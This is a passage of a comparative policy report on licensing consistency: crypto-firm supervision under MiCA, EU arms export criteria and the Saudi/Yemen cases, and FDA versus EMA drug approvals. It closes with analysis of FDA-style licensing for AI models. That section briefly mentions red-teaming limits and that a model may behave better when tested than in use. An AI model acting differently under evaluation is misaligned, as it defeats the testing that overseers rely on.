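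The three regulators also identified two gaps in MiCA's text that would remain even if ESMA made the licensing decisions, and they proposed amendments to close both. A French law of 2019 had let the AMF require an independent cybersecurity audit from crypto firms, but the European Commission took the view that MiCA did not allow authorities to demand cybersecurity certification at the licensing stage. The shared standard thus made it harder for a national authority to keep stricter requirements. Some global exchanges also use a licensed European broker to pass customers' orders to a platform outside the Union, where MiCA's protections may not apply.

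### Licences after the transition period

Firms that operated lawfully before MiCA could continue without a new licence until July 1, 2026, unless their country set an earlier deadline. By August 21, ESMA's public register had 335 entries for 330 companies from 26 home countries. Cash.Online's *Krypto-Regulierung* (2026) counted them by country.

| Home country | Entries on August 21, 2026 | Length of transition period |
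|---|---|---|
| Germany | 79 | 12 months |
| France | 35 | 18 months |
| Netherlands | 29 | 6 months |
| Cyprus | 26 | 18 months |
| Malta | 22 | 18 months |

Malta has nearly 40 entries in the register per million inhabitants, compared with about one in Germany. This difference does not mean that Malta is more lenient, because it had licensed crypto firms under its own law for years and some of them were already there. The register also combines MiCA licences with notifications from banks and other exempt companies, which may account for part of Germany's lead in total entries.

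As with China's provinces, approval rates would be more informative, but they are not public. National authorities must tell ESMA about refusals, but Article 63 requires ESMA to publish details only of firms that obtained a licence.

The dates of the entries suggest that deadlines affected the pace of decisions. June 2026, the last month of the longest transition period, had 75 entries, the most of any month. Of these, 12 were from France and 10 from Cyprus. Germany added 16 in December 2025, just before its deadline. Late applications may explain these increases, but an authority with many applications to decide in the same month also has less time for each.

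### The plan to move supervision to ESMA

On December 4, 2025, the Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise all licensed crypto firms, including small ones that the three regulators would have left to national authorities. Banks and other exempt companies would stay under national supervision unless crypto became their main activity, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025). The proposal was part of a larger package that would also give ESMA power over major stock exchanges and the institutions that settle trades. Mondaq's *The Market Integration Package* explains that the Commission considered the divisions in Europe's capital markets too widespread to fix one sector at a time.

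Many governments objected to the package as a whole, so their objections do not directly measure opinion on crypto. Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) lists twelve countries that wanted safeguards for national powers, including Malta, Luxembourg, Austria and Italy, and three more with reservations, including France. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, argued that the EU should centralise supervision only where this adds real value, and that ESMA would need national authorities' knowledge of local markets.

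Giorgetti's first argument works well for a firm whose customers all live in one country, because a mistake by the national authority harms mainly that country's residents. It is weaker for a platform that uses one licence to serve the whole Union. The MFSA had good local knowledge of its applicant but still left important problems unresolved.

EU finance ministers reached a compromise on October 9, 2026, with Belgium abstaining. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) calls the package the centrepiece of its plan for deeper capital markets. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* reports that the ministers' version would immediately move only the most significant cross-border crypto firms to ESMA supervision. A new executive board of six full-time members would make decisions about the firms ESMA supervises,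 while national authorities would keep their seats on a separate board for rules and strategy. The Commission criticised the ministers for weakening its proposal.

The compromise is close to what the three regulators requested for crypto, which may explain why Austria and Italy could accept it. It is not yet law. The Council still had to finalise its position in October, and negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position.

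If the compromise passes, ESMA alone will decide for the largest crypto firms, as the AI Office does for general-purpose models. Smaller firms will still be able to choose between national authorities. A new exchange could therefore start under a lenient authority and come under ESMA only after it had grown.

### Wording, resources or competition for firms

MiCA's wording allowed the Maltese decision, because an authority that expects a firm to fix its problems soon can conclude that the firm is not "likely to fail" the requirements. But the reviewers worked from the same text and thought the MFSA should have waited, so the wording cannot explain why the MFSA went ahead. A more precise rule, such as requiring firms to settle all enforcement cases before receiving a licence, would have given the MFSA less discretion.

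A lack of resources is an even weaker explanation. The MFSA grew from 230 staff in 2018 to 550 in 2025, and the reviewers gave it their highest rating for resources. Smaller or less experienced authorities might still struggle with complicated applications, but the Maltese case is not evidence that they do.

Competition for firms is a plausible but unproven cause. Buttigieg told BusinessNow.mt that Malta's government had decided in 2017 to make the technology behind crypto-assets a pillar of the economy. He also expected the improvements after the review to make Malta stronger "in attracting companies". But he said that the MFSA's board had pressed the government to regulate the industry, and few firms obtained Maltese licences under the old system, which suggests that the MFSA was willing to turn companies away.

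The passport gives every country some reason to be lenient. The home country gains jobs and tax revenue from a firm it licenses, while most of the customers who would lose money if the firm collapsed may live elsewhere. A strict authority may therefore protect mainly people in other countries, and may lose the firm to another member state. If ESMA supervised these firms, it would have less reason to compete for them, because the Union would gain the same business wherever in it they were based. ESMA could test how much this incentive matters by giving several national authorities the same application and comparing their decisions.

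## Arms export licences in Europe

EU countries also share a licensing test for arms exports, but they have no counterpart to ESMA. Each government decides on its own companies' exports, and Grebe notes in *Harmonized EU Arms Exports Policies in Times of Austerity* that no independent body observes how governments apply the test. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had to apply the same wording to arms exports to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, and they reached different decisions.

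### Eight criteria and the "clear risk" test

European weapons helped Iraq build up its forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and the resulting scandal led governments to work towards common rules. *The review of the EU Common Position on arms exports* (Bromley, 2012) describes how these rules began as a list of criteria in 1991–92, became a code of conduct in 1998, and then became legally binding through the Council of the EU's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008). The Common Position requires governments to assess each export licence application against eight criteria.

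| Criterion | Subject | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treaties, sanctions and arms embargoes | Refuse if the export would be inconsistent with them |
| 2 | Human rights and the laws of war in the destination country | Refuse if there is a clear risk of repression or serious violations |
| 3 | Conflict inside the destination country | Refuse if the export would provoke, prolong or aggravate it |
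| 4 | Regional peace | Refuse if there is a clear risk of aggression against another country |
| 5 | Security of EU countries and their allies | Take it into account |
| 6 | The buyer's record on terrorism and international law | Take it into account |
| 7 | Diversion to other users or countries | Consider the risk |
| 8 | The buyer's economy and development | Take them into account |

The dispute over Yemen turned mainly on criterion two, which requires governments to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer "might" use the equipment in serious violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. A theoretical danger is not enough to count as a "clear" risk, but because of the word "might", a government need not expect the misuse to happen. Suppose two governments both see a one in ten chance that a buyer will use their bombs in an unlawful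 attack. One could call this a clear risk and the other could disagree without either misreading the text.

An official User's Guide tries to narrow differences between European governments' licensing decisions. *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade*, an English Court of Appeal judgment (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019), quotes the guide's advice to examine the buyer's record, its commitments and its capacity to honour them. Under the guide, isolated violations do not necessarily justify refusing a licence, but a pattern should cause serious concern. The guide also says that governments are "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations".

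Governments may consider jobs and commercial interests, but these must not affect how they apply the criteria. A government that is unsure whether a risk is clear may grant the licence, but it cannot approve an export without reliable knowledge of who will use the weapons and how.

### The 2025 revision

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (April 2025) rewrote the arms export criteria but kept the phrase "clear risk". The old human rights clause required governments to refuse a licence only when the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. The new one adds serious gender-based violence and other serious human rights violations, and covers equipment that would "facilitate" abuses as well as equipment used to commit them. Criterion seven now includes the risk that a buyer will help someone evade sanctions. Criterion three, however, now protects the buyer's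 "legitimate and lawful security and defence", which could help a government justify sales to a state fighting rebels.

The revision also asks governments to exchange more information on particular destinations and to consult each other on their risk assessments. The Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on Arms Export Control* (2025), adopted the same day, renewed governments' commitment to bring national policies closer together. According to Maletta (2025), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the European Commission's plans for rearmament after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine have added to the pressure to do so, because countries that produce weapons jointly need compatible export policies. But the revision did not change the article that leaves each decision to "the national discretion of each Member State". Governments must review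 the text again by April 2030.

### How one country consults another about a refusal

A government that refuses a licence under the criteria must send the details and its reasons to all the other governments. The procedure is meant to stop undercutting, in which one country takes a sale that another has refused on principle.

Suppose Belgium refuses in March 2026 to license 200 armoured vehicles for a foreign police force, because it sees a clear risk that officers will use them against peaceful protesters. It notifies the other 26 governments. In January 2028 a Spanish company applies to sell essentially identical vehicles to the same force. Because Belgium's refusal is less than three years old, Spain must consult Belgium before granting the licence. Belgium explains its evidence, but Spain thinks the police have improved under a new commander and approves the sale. Spain must then notify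 Belgium and explain its reasoning in detail.

Belgium can do nothing more under the procedure. A US department that opposes an export licence can take its objection as far as the President, but no higher authority can settle the matter between Belgium and Spain. If the Spanish company had applied in April 2029, Spain would not have had to consult Belgium.

The duty also depends on which country acts first. If Spain had approved its sale before Belgium considered one, Spain would have had nobody to consult, and Belgium could have refused later without asking Spain why it had agreed. The Common Position does not define "essentially identical", so Spain might argue that vehicles with thicker armour were a different transaction. National procedures also determine whether a negative answer to an early enquiry counts as a refusal, so if Belgian officials had only advised the company not to apply,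 Spain might never have heard of the case.

When a European country refuses an arms export licence, the decision binds only that country, so the buyer can still obtain the arms if another country is willing to supply them, whereas a refusal under the AI Act's market surveillance procedure applies across the Union unless another authority or the Commission objects.

### Germany, France and Britain on arms for Saudi Arabia

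A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen in March 2015, at the request of Yemen's president. All three exporters kept supplying Saudi Arabia at first, but their policies diverged in 2018.

| Country | Decisions | Value of exports to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | In March 2018 the new government agreed to stop approving exports to countries directly involved in the war, with protection for some existing deals. In November 2018 it also halted deliveries it had already licensed. | Licences worth about €416 million in the first nine months of 2018 |
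| France | Continued to export throughout | Orders worth about €1 billion in 2018 |
| United Kingdom | Continued until June 2019, then paused new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen. It resumed them in July 2020. | Licences worth about £4.7 billion from March 2015 to mid-2019, and £1.4 billion from July to September 2020 |

The values show how much was at stake for each country but do not measure strictness. A licence may not lead to a delivery, an order may take years to fulfil, and the British figures leave out open licences, which set no limit on the value of shipments. Britain left the EU on January 31, 2020, but still used the same criteria for the July 2020 decision. It now uses its own Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, set out in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025).

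Some of the disagreement was about facts. The British government had liaison officers at Saudi headquarters and, unlike outside investigators, saw Saudi reports on most of the missions it examined. The government sometimes concluded that an airstrike had not happened when a United Nations panel thought it had. A government without this access could reasonably have judged the Saudi air force more harshly.

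But better information would not have removed the difference between Britain and Germany, because Germany's 2018 rule depended on whether a country was taking part in the war, not on how it chose its targets. Germany could have accepted every British finding about the airstrikes and still refused licences. Article 3 of the Common Position allows this by letting governments adopt stricter policies than the criteria require. Saferworld, a group that works to prevent violent conflict, describes the same split among governments more widely. Some exported and said they complied with the common rules, while others refused under policies outside those rules or in addition to them.

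Governments also disagreed about which facts mattered, even when they did not dispute the basic facts. Germany was still approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia in autumn 2018 but halted them after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul that October. President Emmanuel Macron of France dismissed calls to stop arms sales over the murder as demagoguery. The British government considered what the murder revealed about Saudi attitudes to international law, but decided that the treatment of dissidents was separate from the conduct of the air war.

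Germany's halt also affected other countries' exports because European countries build many weapons together. Britain sells the Typhoon fighter to Saudi Arabia, but German companies make some of its parts. In February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, urged Germany to exempt such projects, and the following month Berlin relaxed its rules for them while extending the general halt. Buyers can therefore turn to the most lenient supplier for a weapon built in one country, but they need the strictest partner's consent for one built jointly. Under the 2025 revision, partners in joint projects "may use facilitating mechanisms" to reach decisions, but none of them is obliged to agree. Germany said in January 2024 that it would no longer block a British sale of Typhoons, citing Saudi Arabia's help in shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. This change of policy did not depend on a new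 finding about past airstrikes in Yemen.

### What the 2019 judgment required

Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged the government's December 2015 decision to keep licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2017. Officials had advised that the decision was "finely balanced", and the judges took this as a reason to be especially cautious about interfering.

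On June 20, 2019, the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on a single ground. The Ministry of Defence had recorded alleged violations in a database called the Tracker but had not tried to decide whether any of them broke the law. An early version included the question "IHL breach?" (international humanitarian law) beside each incident, but officials never answered it and later removed it.

The government argued that an exporting state is not a court and could not be expected to rule on another country's military operations. Etherton and his colleagues replied that the government could not claim to understand the airstrikes better than outside investigators and also say that it was in no position to judge them. They also asked how ministers could rationally conclude that British training and Saudi promises were working without finding out whether violations had continued. They held that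 it was irrational, and therefore unlawful, not to try to find out.

The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2019) explains that the government had to assess past incidents where it could, then use its conclusions to estimate the future risk. The court did not order an immediate suspension of licences, and CAAT had not asked for one. The government itself paused new licences while it reconsidered, though CAAT's *UK Arms Sales to Saudi Arabia* describes the ruling as an order to halt sales.

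### How the government decided again

The Ministry of Defence gave each incident to a panel of a military lawyer, an airman experienced with air-delivered weapons and someone who knew the situation in Yemen. Popplewell and Henshaw, the High Court judges who heard CAAT's second case, describe the method in detail in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT* (2023).

By October 2019 the Tracker contained 486 incidents, of which the ministry thought 331 had probably happened. The panel sorted these credible incidents into possible breaches, unlikely breaches and cases with too little information. Officials treated every possible breach as an established one when they assessed future risk, which made the method stricter than it may sound. The panel could not reach a view on about half of the credible incidents attributed to Saudi Arabia. Among the rest, it found more than four unlikely breaches for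 every possible one.

On July 7, 2020, the trade secretary decided to resume licensing. The possible breaches had occurred at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons, so she considered them isolated incidents, not a pattern. She concluded that Saudi Arabia intended to obey the law and was able to, and that there was no clear risk of serious violations.

CAAT sued again, arguing that the government had missed many breaches and had irrationally denied that they formed a pattern. On June 6, 2023, the High Court dismissed the claim. The judges held that ministers could rely on the fall in credible allegations during the war and on the Saudis' willingness to accept British training and advice. They also rejected CAAT's argument based on the number of violations the UN panel reported, partly because the government had images and intelligence that the panel lacked.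 The UK government's *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023) welcomed the judgment and said that officials would continue to use the revised method.

### How far the courts supervised the test

The judges treated criterion two as a legal test, so a minister who found a clear risk could not have approved the sale for political reasons, such as protecting jobs or the alliance with Saudi Arabia. Courts can also require ministers to make reasonable inquiries, as in the 2019 judgment, but they do not decide for themselves whether a risk is clear. Popplewell and Henshaw thought it would be "positively dangerous" for a court to replace the experts' assessments of individual incidents with its own, because the experts had more information and experience.

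Both courts declined to define a "serious" violation. The High Court suggested that the attacker's degree of fault would matter, but left the point open. Ministers therefore kept control over the threshold of risk and over much of what counted as a serious violation.

Secrecy made the government's decision harder to challenge. CAAT's own lawyers could not see the classified evidence, so security-cleared special advocates argued about it in closed hearings. Even the judges saw only part of the material behind the decision, often in summary.

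Gaps in the evidence also helped the exporter. The government did not count the incidents it could not assess as possible breaches, although it did search them for patterns. CAAT argued that the government should have asked the Saudis for more information, but the court accepted that asking about every incident could damage relations for little benefit. US law requires a positive finding of safety before a reactor may operate. If export law had similarly required proof that the weapons would be used lawfully, the same gaps would have counted against the licence.

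British judges asked only whether a reasonable minister could have approved the sales, so the case does not show that Germany was wrong to stop its exports. Officials once called the evidence finely balanced, and a refusal might well have survived the same review.

### Whether the criteria brought decisions closer

Bromley and Brzoska (2008) used quantitative data on arms exports to test whether the 1998 code had made national policies more restrictive or more alike. They found that some of the code's values influenced exports and others did not, and saw little evidence that policies had become more alike. Their study came out before the criteria became legally binding, so it cannot show whether the 2008 text was more effective.

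Grebe's later study, commissioned by the Greens in the European Parliament, compared five years of exports with a database that rates recipient countries against the eight criteria. Grebe found that the common standards had brought some improvement, but that governments still interpreted and applied the criteria differently. The cases include Russia, North Africa, and Saudi Arabia before the Yemen war. Grebe's conclusion is more favourable than Bromley and Brzoska's, perhaps because Grebe also gives weight to shared procedures such as the exchange of refusals, which governments can adopt while still making different decisions.

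An article from the London School of Economics (LSE) discusses data on small arms that suggest a limited effect on restraint. EU countries sent these weapons more often to the countries with the best human rights records than to those with the worst, but only for a brief period in the early 2000s. This measures whether exports became more restrictive, not whether governments became more alike, since they could all have become equally permissive.

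Officials' own accounts of the 1998 code's effect are ambiguous. SIPRI research found that information from other governments was crucial to licensing decisions, but that officials were unwilling to acknowledge that the code pushed them towards more similar or more restrictive exports. They may have been protecting their governments' claim to independence.

Export totals are a poor measure of agreement because they depend on what each country makes and who wants to buy it. France would sell more fighter jets than Ireland even if both applied the same threshold. A better study would compare decisions on essentially identical sales. The consultation procedure produces pairs of such decisions, but the Common Position requires governments to keep them confidential. The Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports covers licences granted and refused in 2024. However,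 refusal rates can mislead, since companies may not apply for sales they expect their government to block.

### The case for national discretion

Defenders of national control argue that selling weapons can commit a country to an ally for decades. The EU treaties have long exempted the arms trade from many common rules, and the Common Position recognises governments' wish to maintain a defence industry and states' right to supply others with the means of self-defence. It is also hard to predict how a foreign army will behave. The British judges quoted Lord Bingham's remark that "reasonable and informed minds may differ" about future human behaviour, and stressed that ministers must answer to Parliament for such judgements.

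National discretion also protects stricter governments. The Common Position sets a minimum, so Germany could stop its exports without persuading France. If a single European body had made the decision, Germany might have had to accept a common policy that allowed them. Something similar happened in crypto regulation, where the Commission's reading of MiCA prevented France from keeping a cybersecurity requirement that went beyond the shared rules.

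*The EU needs an effective common arms export policy* (Besch and Oppenheim, 2019) argues that the lack of coherence harms the EU's strategic interests and credibility. Ministers answer to their own voters, which is also a weaker safeguard when the consequences fall on other countries. During the 1991 Gulf War, European governments faced the possibility that weapons made in the EU would be used against their own troops or their allies. Under criterion five, each exporting country must now consider that danger, but it still makes the final judgement on the risk to its neighbours' soldiers.

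The argument for discretion is strongest when governments disagree about alliances or about arming any country at war, and weaker as a reason for them to assess the same airstrikes separately with unequal information. Britain could have shared more of what it learned from Saudi mission reports, as far as secrecy allowed, and Germany would still have been free to refuse export licences.

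## Medicines approval in the United States and the European Union

American and European medicines regulators apply different legal tests to the same drugs but usually agree, whereas European governments often disagree about arms exports even though they apply the same criteria. A company that wants to sell a new drug in both markets needs a licence from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and another from the European Commission, which acts on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The FDA and the EMA have separately assessed hundreds of the same products, and researchers have compared the results.

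### The two legal tests

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* prohibits marketing a new drug in the United States without an approved application. In 1962 Congress let the government refuse a drug on either of two main grounds, quoted in OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*. One is too little information to determine whether the drug is safe, and the other is a "lack of substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its label claims. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works.

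The 1962 wording does not mention weighing benefits against risks. But nearly every effective drug harms some patients, so the FDA can hardly call a drug safe without considering its benefits. Since 2012 the statute has also required a structured assessment of benefits and risks.

EU law explicitly requires authorities to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. Under the medicines directive's chapter *Placing on the Market*, they must refuse a drug if "the risk-benefit balance is not considered to be favourable" or if the applicant has not sufficiently substantiated its efficacy. For Union-wide licences, *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) requires refusal if the applicant "has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" quality, safety or efficacy. The European Parliament has given final approval to a reform of these laws. The compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Directive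 on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), keeps a positive balance of benefits and risks as a fundamental principle. The new laws take effect 20 days after publication, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*.

| Part of the test | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Shown to be safe for the use on the label | Demonstrated, with benefits that outweigh the risks |
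| Effectiveness | "Substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies | Sufficiently substantiated |
| Numerical threshold | None | None |
| Decider unsure | Refusal | Refusal |
| Deciding authority | The FDA | The Commission, on the EMA's advice |

American law is more specific about the kind of evidence a company must produce, while European law is more specific about how the regulator must compare a drug's benefits and risks. Both put the burden of proof on the company, and neither sets a number for how well a drug must work or how much harm it may do.

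### How often the agencies agree

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications that had an outcome at both agencies between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91% of cases, and agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

In most of the early disagreements, the FDA turned down a drug that the EMA had accepted, then approved it later. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that most of these later approvals relied on extra data that the EMA had seen during its first review. The EMA can pause a review while the company supplies more information, so some of these disagreements came from differences in procedure and timing.

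Only two disagreements remained at the end. The EMA had approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, while the FDA had approved neither. According to the EMA's *Translarna*, the agency's committee has since recommended against renewing ataluren's licence because further study did not confirm that it works.

The most common reason for disagreement was that the agencies drew different conclusions about a drug's effectiveness, often from the same data. The second most common was that companies had submitted different data to the two agencies. In a later case, the agencies disagreed about whether glutamine was effective for sickle cell disease. The FDA approved it because trial patients taking it had fewer hospital visits for sickle cell crises than those on a placebo, but the EMA's committee concluded that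 the main study had not shown this reduction.

The 91% figure probably overstates how alike the agencies are. The study left out drugs that only one agency had decided on. For example, the FDA approved a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in 2017, but its maker withdrew the European application in 2019 after the EMA's committee raised questions. Agreement is also likely to be high whenever both agencies approve most applications. Two regulators that each approved 95% of drugs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

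Studies of other decisions give a wider range. Kadam summarised the FDA's comparison of generic drugs (copies of existing medicines). *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US* compared decisions on whether companies must study a new drug in children. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported on requests for the special status that each agency gives to promising drugs early in their development.

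| Decision | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| New drugs, final decision, 2014–2016 | 98% |
| Generic drugs, 2017–2020 | 95% |
| New drugs, first decision, 2014–2016 | 91% |
| Required studies in children | 109 of 131 (83%) |
| Special status for promising drugs, 2016–2020 | 93 of 151 (62%) |

The agencies agreed least about which drugs to designate as promising, a decision they made with the least evidence. They granted and refused this status in roughly equal numbers, so regulators deciding at random would have agreed about half the time. In most of the 58 disagreements, the agencies interpreted the same data differently.

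*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) tracked 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved before any other agency, using a fast route for drugs with preliminary evidence. By January 2025, the EU had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. The other eight had no EU approval record, which does not necessarily mean the EU refused them, because the study included drugs whether or not their makers had applied there. When the FDA and EMA relied on the same trial, the EMA often looked at later results, typically from about four and a half months after the FDA's, or at a broader group of patients.

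Raw approval counts are even less informative. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) reports that between 2013 and 2023, the FDA approved 185 new drugs that the EMA did not, and the EMA approved 42 that the FDA did not. Some of these differences arose because companies never applied to the second agency or used national licensing routes in Europe.

### Two Alzheimer's drugs

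Aducanumab and lecanemab clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Both drugs can also cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. The FDA approved them, but the EMA initially rejected both.

Biogen stopped its two large trials of aducanumab early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, then reanalysed the results, which were inconsistent. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 through its accelerated route, which accepts an indirect measure of benefit but requires the company to confirm later that patients do better. The FDA took the reduction in amyloid as that measure, citing the lack of other treatments. The EMA saw too little evidence that removing amyloid slows Alzheimer's disease, so it found no convincing benefit to weigh against the risk to the brain.

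Lau and Seifert attribute the split partly to small differences between the agencies' routes for early approval. But the EMA could have used a similar EU route if it had trusted the amyloid measure. The main cause was therefore that the agencies judged the same evidence differently, though the American route made it easier to act on a favourable judgement. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022 and abandoned the drug in 2024 without completing the study meant to confirm its benefit.

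The evidence for lecanemab was stronger, since a large trial had found that it modestly slowed patients' decline. The FDA approved it in 2023. In 2024 the EMA's committee concluded that this benefit did not outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. After re-examining the drug, it reversed this decision in November, but excluded patients with two copies of a gene variant that greatly increases the risk. The FDA had allowed those patients to take the drug, with a prominent warning.

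The legal tests explain little of this disagreement, because both agencies accepted that the drug had some effect and weighed it against the same danger. They differed over how much risk patients should be allowed to take. The EMA resolved its doubts by narrowing the group of patients, so both agencies now support the drug's use but still differ on which patients may take it.

Lau and Seifert suggest that the EMA may be more cautious because its committee has members from every EU country, while the FDA has agreed speed targets with the companies whose fees help fund it. This explanation fits the Alzheimer's drugs, but in Kashoki and colleagues' sample the EMA approved more drugs at the first attempt than the FDA. The EMA also accepted roxadustat, an anaemia drug that the FDA rejected over the risk of blood clots.

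### Why different laws produce similar decisions

The agencies worked through the International Council for Harmonisation to help create common guidelines for testing medicines. The council also set a shared format for applications. A company can therefore design one set of trials for both markets and reuse much of the paperwork. Companies have good reason to do this because large trials are expensive and meeting the stricter agency's requirements will often satisfy the other. However, *Similar but not the same* (2024), by the biological drug manufacturer Mabion, notes that applicants still need separate strategies and sometimes extra studies. For cell and gene therapies, companies mostly submitted the same trials to both agencies, but only a handful of trials provided identical evidence, according to Craven (2025), in *Study*.

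Officials at the two agencies also talk regularly. The agencies signed a confidentiality agreement in 2003 and set up their first joint expert group, on cancer and blood diseases, a year later. They can also advise a company together before it begins its trials. The EMA credits this cooperation with bringing the agencies' decisions closer together, but says that the expert groups do not make decisions jointly. Formal joint advice cannot explain much of the agreement between their decisions, since only one of the 42 drugs that received special status from both agencies had been the subject of such advice. The National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* found that the agencies usually work separately and rarely review a drug in parallel.

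The requirements have also become more alike. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that European regulators once accepted weaker experiments and summaries of trial data. European standards then rose, and many observers now consider them stricter than American standards. Competition for companies might have pushed American standards down instead. No study has separated the effects of shared guidelines, regular contact and common trials, so it is unclear which matters most.

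### A medicines-style regulator for AI

Supporters of licensing for frontier models often cite the FDA, as Salvador (2024) does in *Certified Safe*. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to sell them. A licence requirement might likewise force AI developers to learn more about their models.

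Carpenter and Ezell explain why the threat of refusal is so effective. A drug company does more testing because it knows the regulator will want more proof than the company itself would. It also needs the same regulator to approve its next product, which gives it a reason to behave well. The AI Now Institute considers fines a weaker incentive because large technology companies can budget for them.

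The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, with a label that specifies the disease and the dose, but a general-purpose AI model has no such label. The same model might help one person write software and another break into a hospital's network, so two regulators weighing benefits against risks could disagree about which uses to count even before they looked at any test results. Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty.

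It is also harder to say which AI product a regulator has approved. A molecule stays the same after approval, but users can retrain a model or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients who took the same pill, but reports about a heavily modified model may describe different systems.

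Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for. They have standard ways to measure liver damage, for instance, and can estimate how often a drug causes it. AI testers have no comparable indicators for catastrophic risk. They often rely on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, but this mainly finds dangers the experts have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

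Regulators who judged AI models on evidence like this might agree less often than the FDA and the EMA do on finished drugs. The two agencies' 62% agreement on promising drugs may be a better guide to AI licensing than their 98% agreement on final approvals, although even those early decisions drew on established ways of testing medicines.

A licence to sell would also come too late to prevent some of the dangers. An unapproved drug hurts no one while it sits on a shelf, but thieves can steal a model's weights before its release. Models can also cause harm before anyone decides to release them, as they did during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026. Mark and Scher see the FDA's staged process as a useful example because a regulator could review a model at several points in its development, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

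Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not yet exist. They think the biggest obstacles are weak enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks to test for. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement after approval. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. That record is a reason not to let AI developers release a model first and prove its safety afterwards.

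Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out a medicines-style system. In 1906 the US government could only remove most drugs from the market after they went on sale. It began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting, could similarly produce the knowledge that a licensing system needs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it. Salvador also favours preparing in stages, but wants the most urgent steps to begin immediately.

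Some critics oppose FDA-style licensing of AI altogether. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* criticised a call by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, for formal licensing of frontier models, which the administration later backed away from. But the newsletter considered the June export order against Anthropic far worse than the FDA's red tape, because officials gave no public explanation. It wanted Congress to set clear standards instead. Supporters of licensing also want developers to know in advance what they must prove.

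Carpenter and Ezell think that common requirements would matter more for AI than for medicines. If the EMA refuses a drug that the FDA has approved, the refusal still protects most European patients. Refusing to license an AI model in Europe would do much less if hackers could use it from another country to attack European hospitals. They therefore favour at least shared minimum rules, but worry that complete uniformity would stop countries from learning from each other's experiments.

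## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A legislature that wants consistent decisions about AI models can require every authority to apply the same test, give the decision to one authority, or do both. The Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* warns that policymakers routinely confuse choices of this kind, such as how centralised a power should be and whether agencies must coordinate. The eight cases combine a shared test and a single decision-maker in different ways.

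| Case | Same test for every decider? | One authority decides? | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on Anthropic | No, three statutes | No, two departments and two courts | One court blocked the Pentagon's exclusion and another upheld it |
| Bills in the US Congress | Only within each bill | Usually, within each bill | None, since Congress has not passed any of them |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for each type of product | Only for general-purpose models and some systems | The Commission has not yet had to settle a dispute |
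| United Kingdom | No | No | No regulator can block a model for being too dangerous |
| China | Yes, with numerical pass marks | One agency, at provincial and central level | Unknown, because the agency does not publish refusals |
| Crypto firms in the EU | Yes | No, national authorities | Reviewers found that Malta had licensed a firm too early |
| Arms exports in Europe | Yes | No, national governments | Germany stopped sales to Saudi Arabia, France continued, and Britain paused and resumed |
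| Medicines | No | No, one authority on each side of the Atlantic | Same first decision on 91% of new drugs, and same final decision on 98% |

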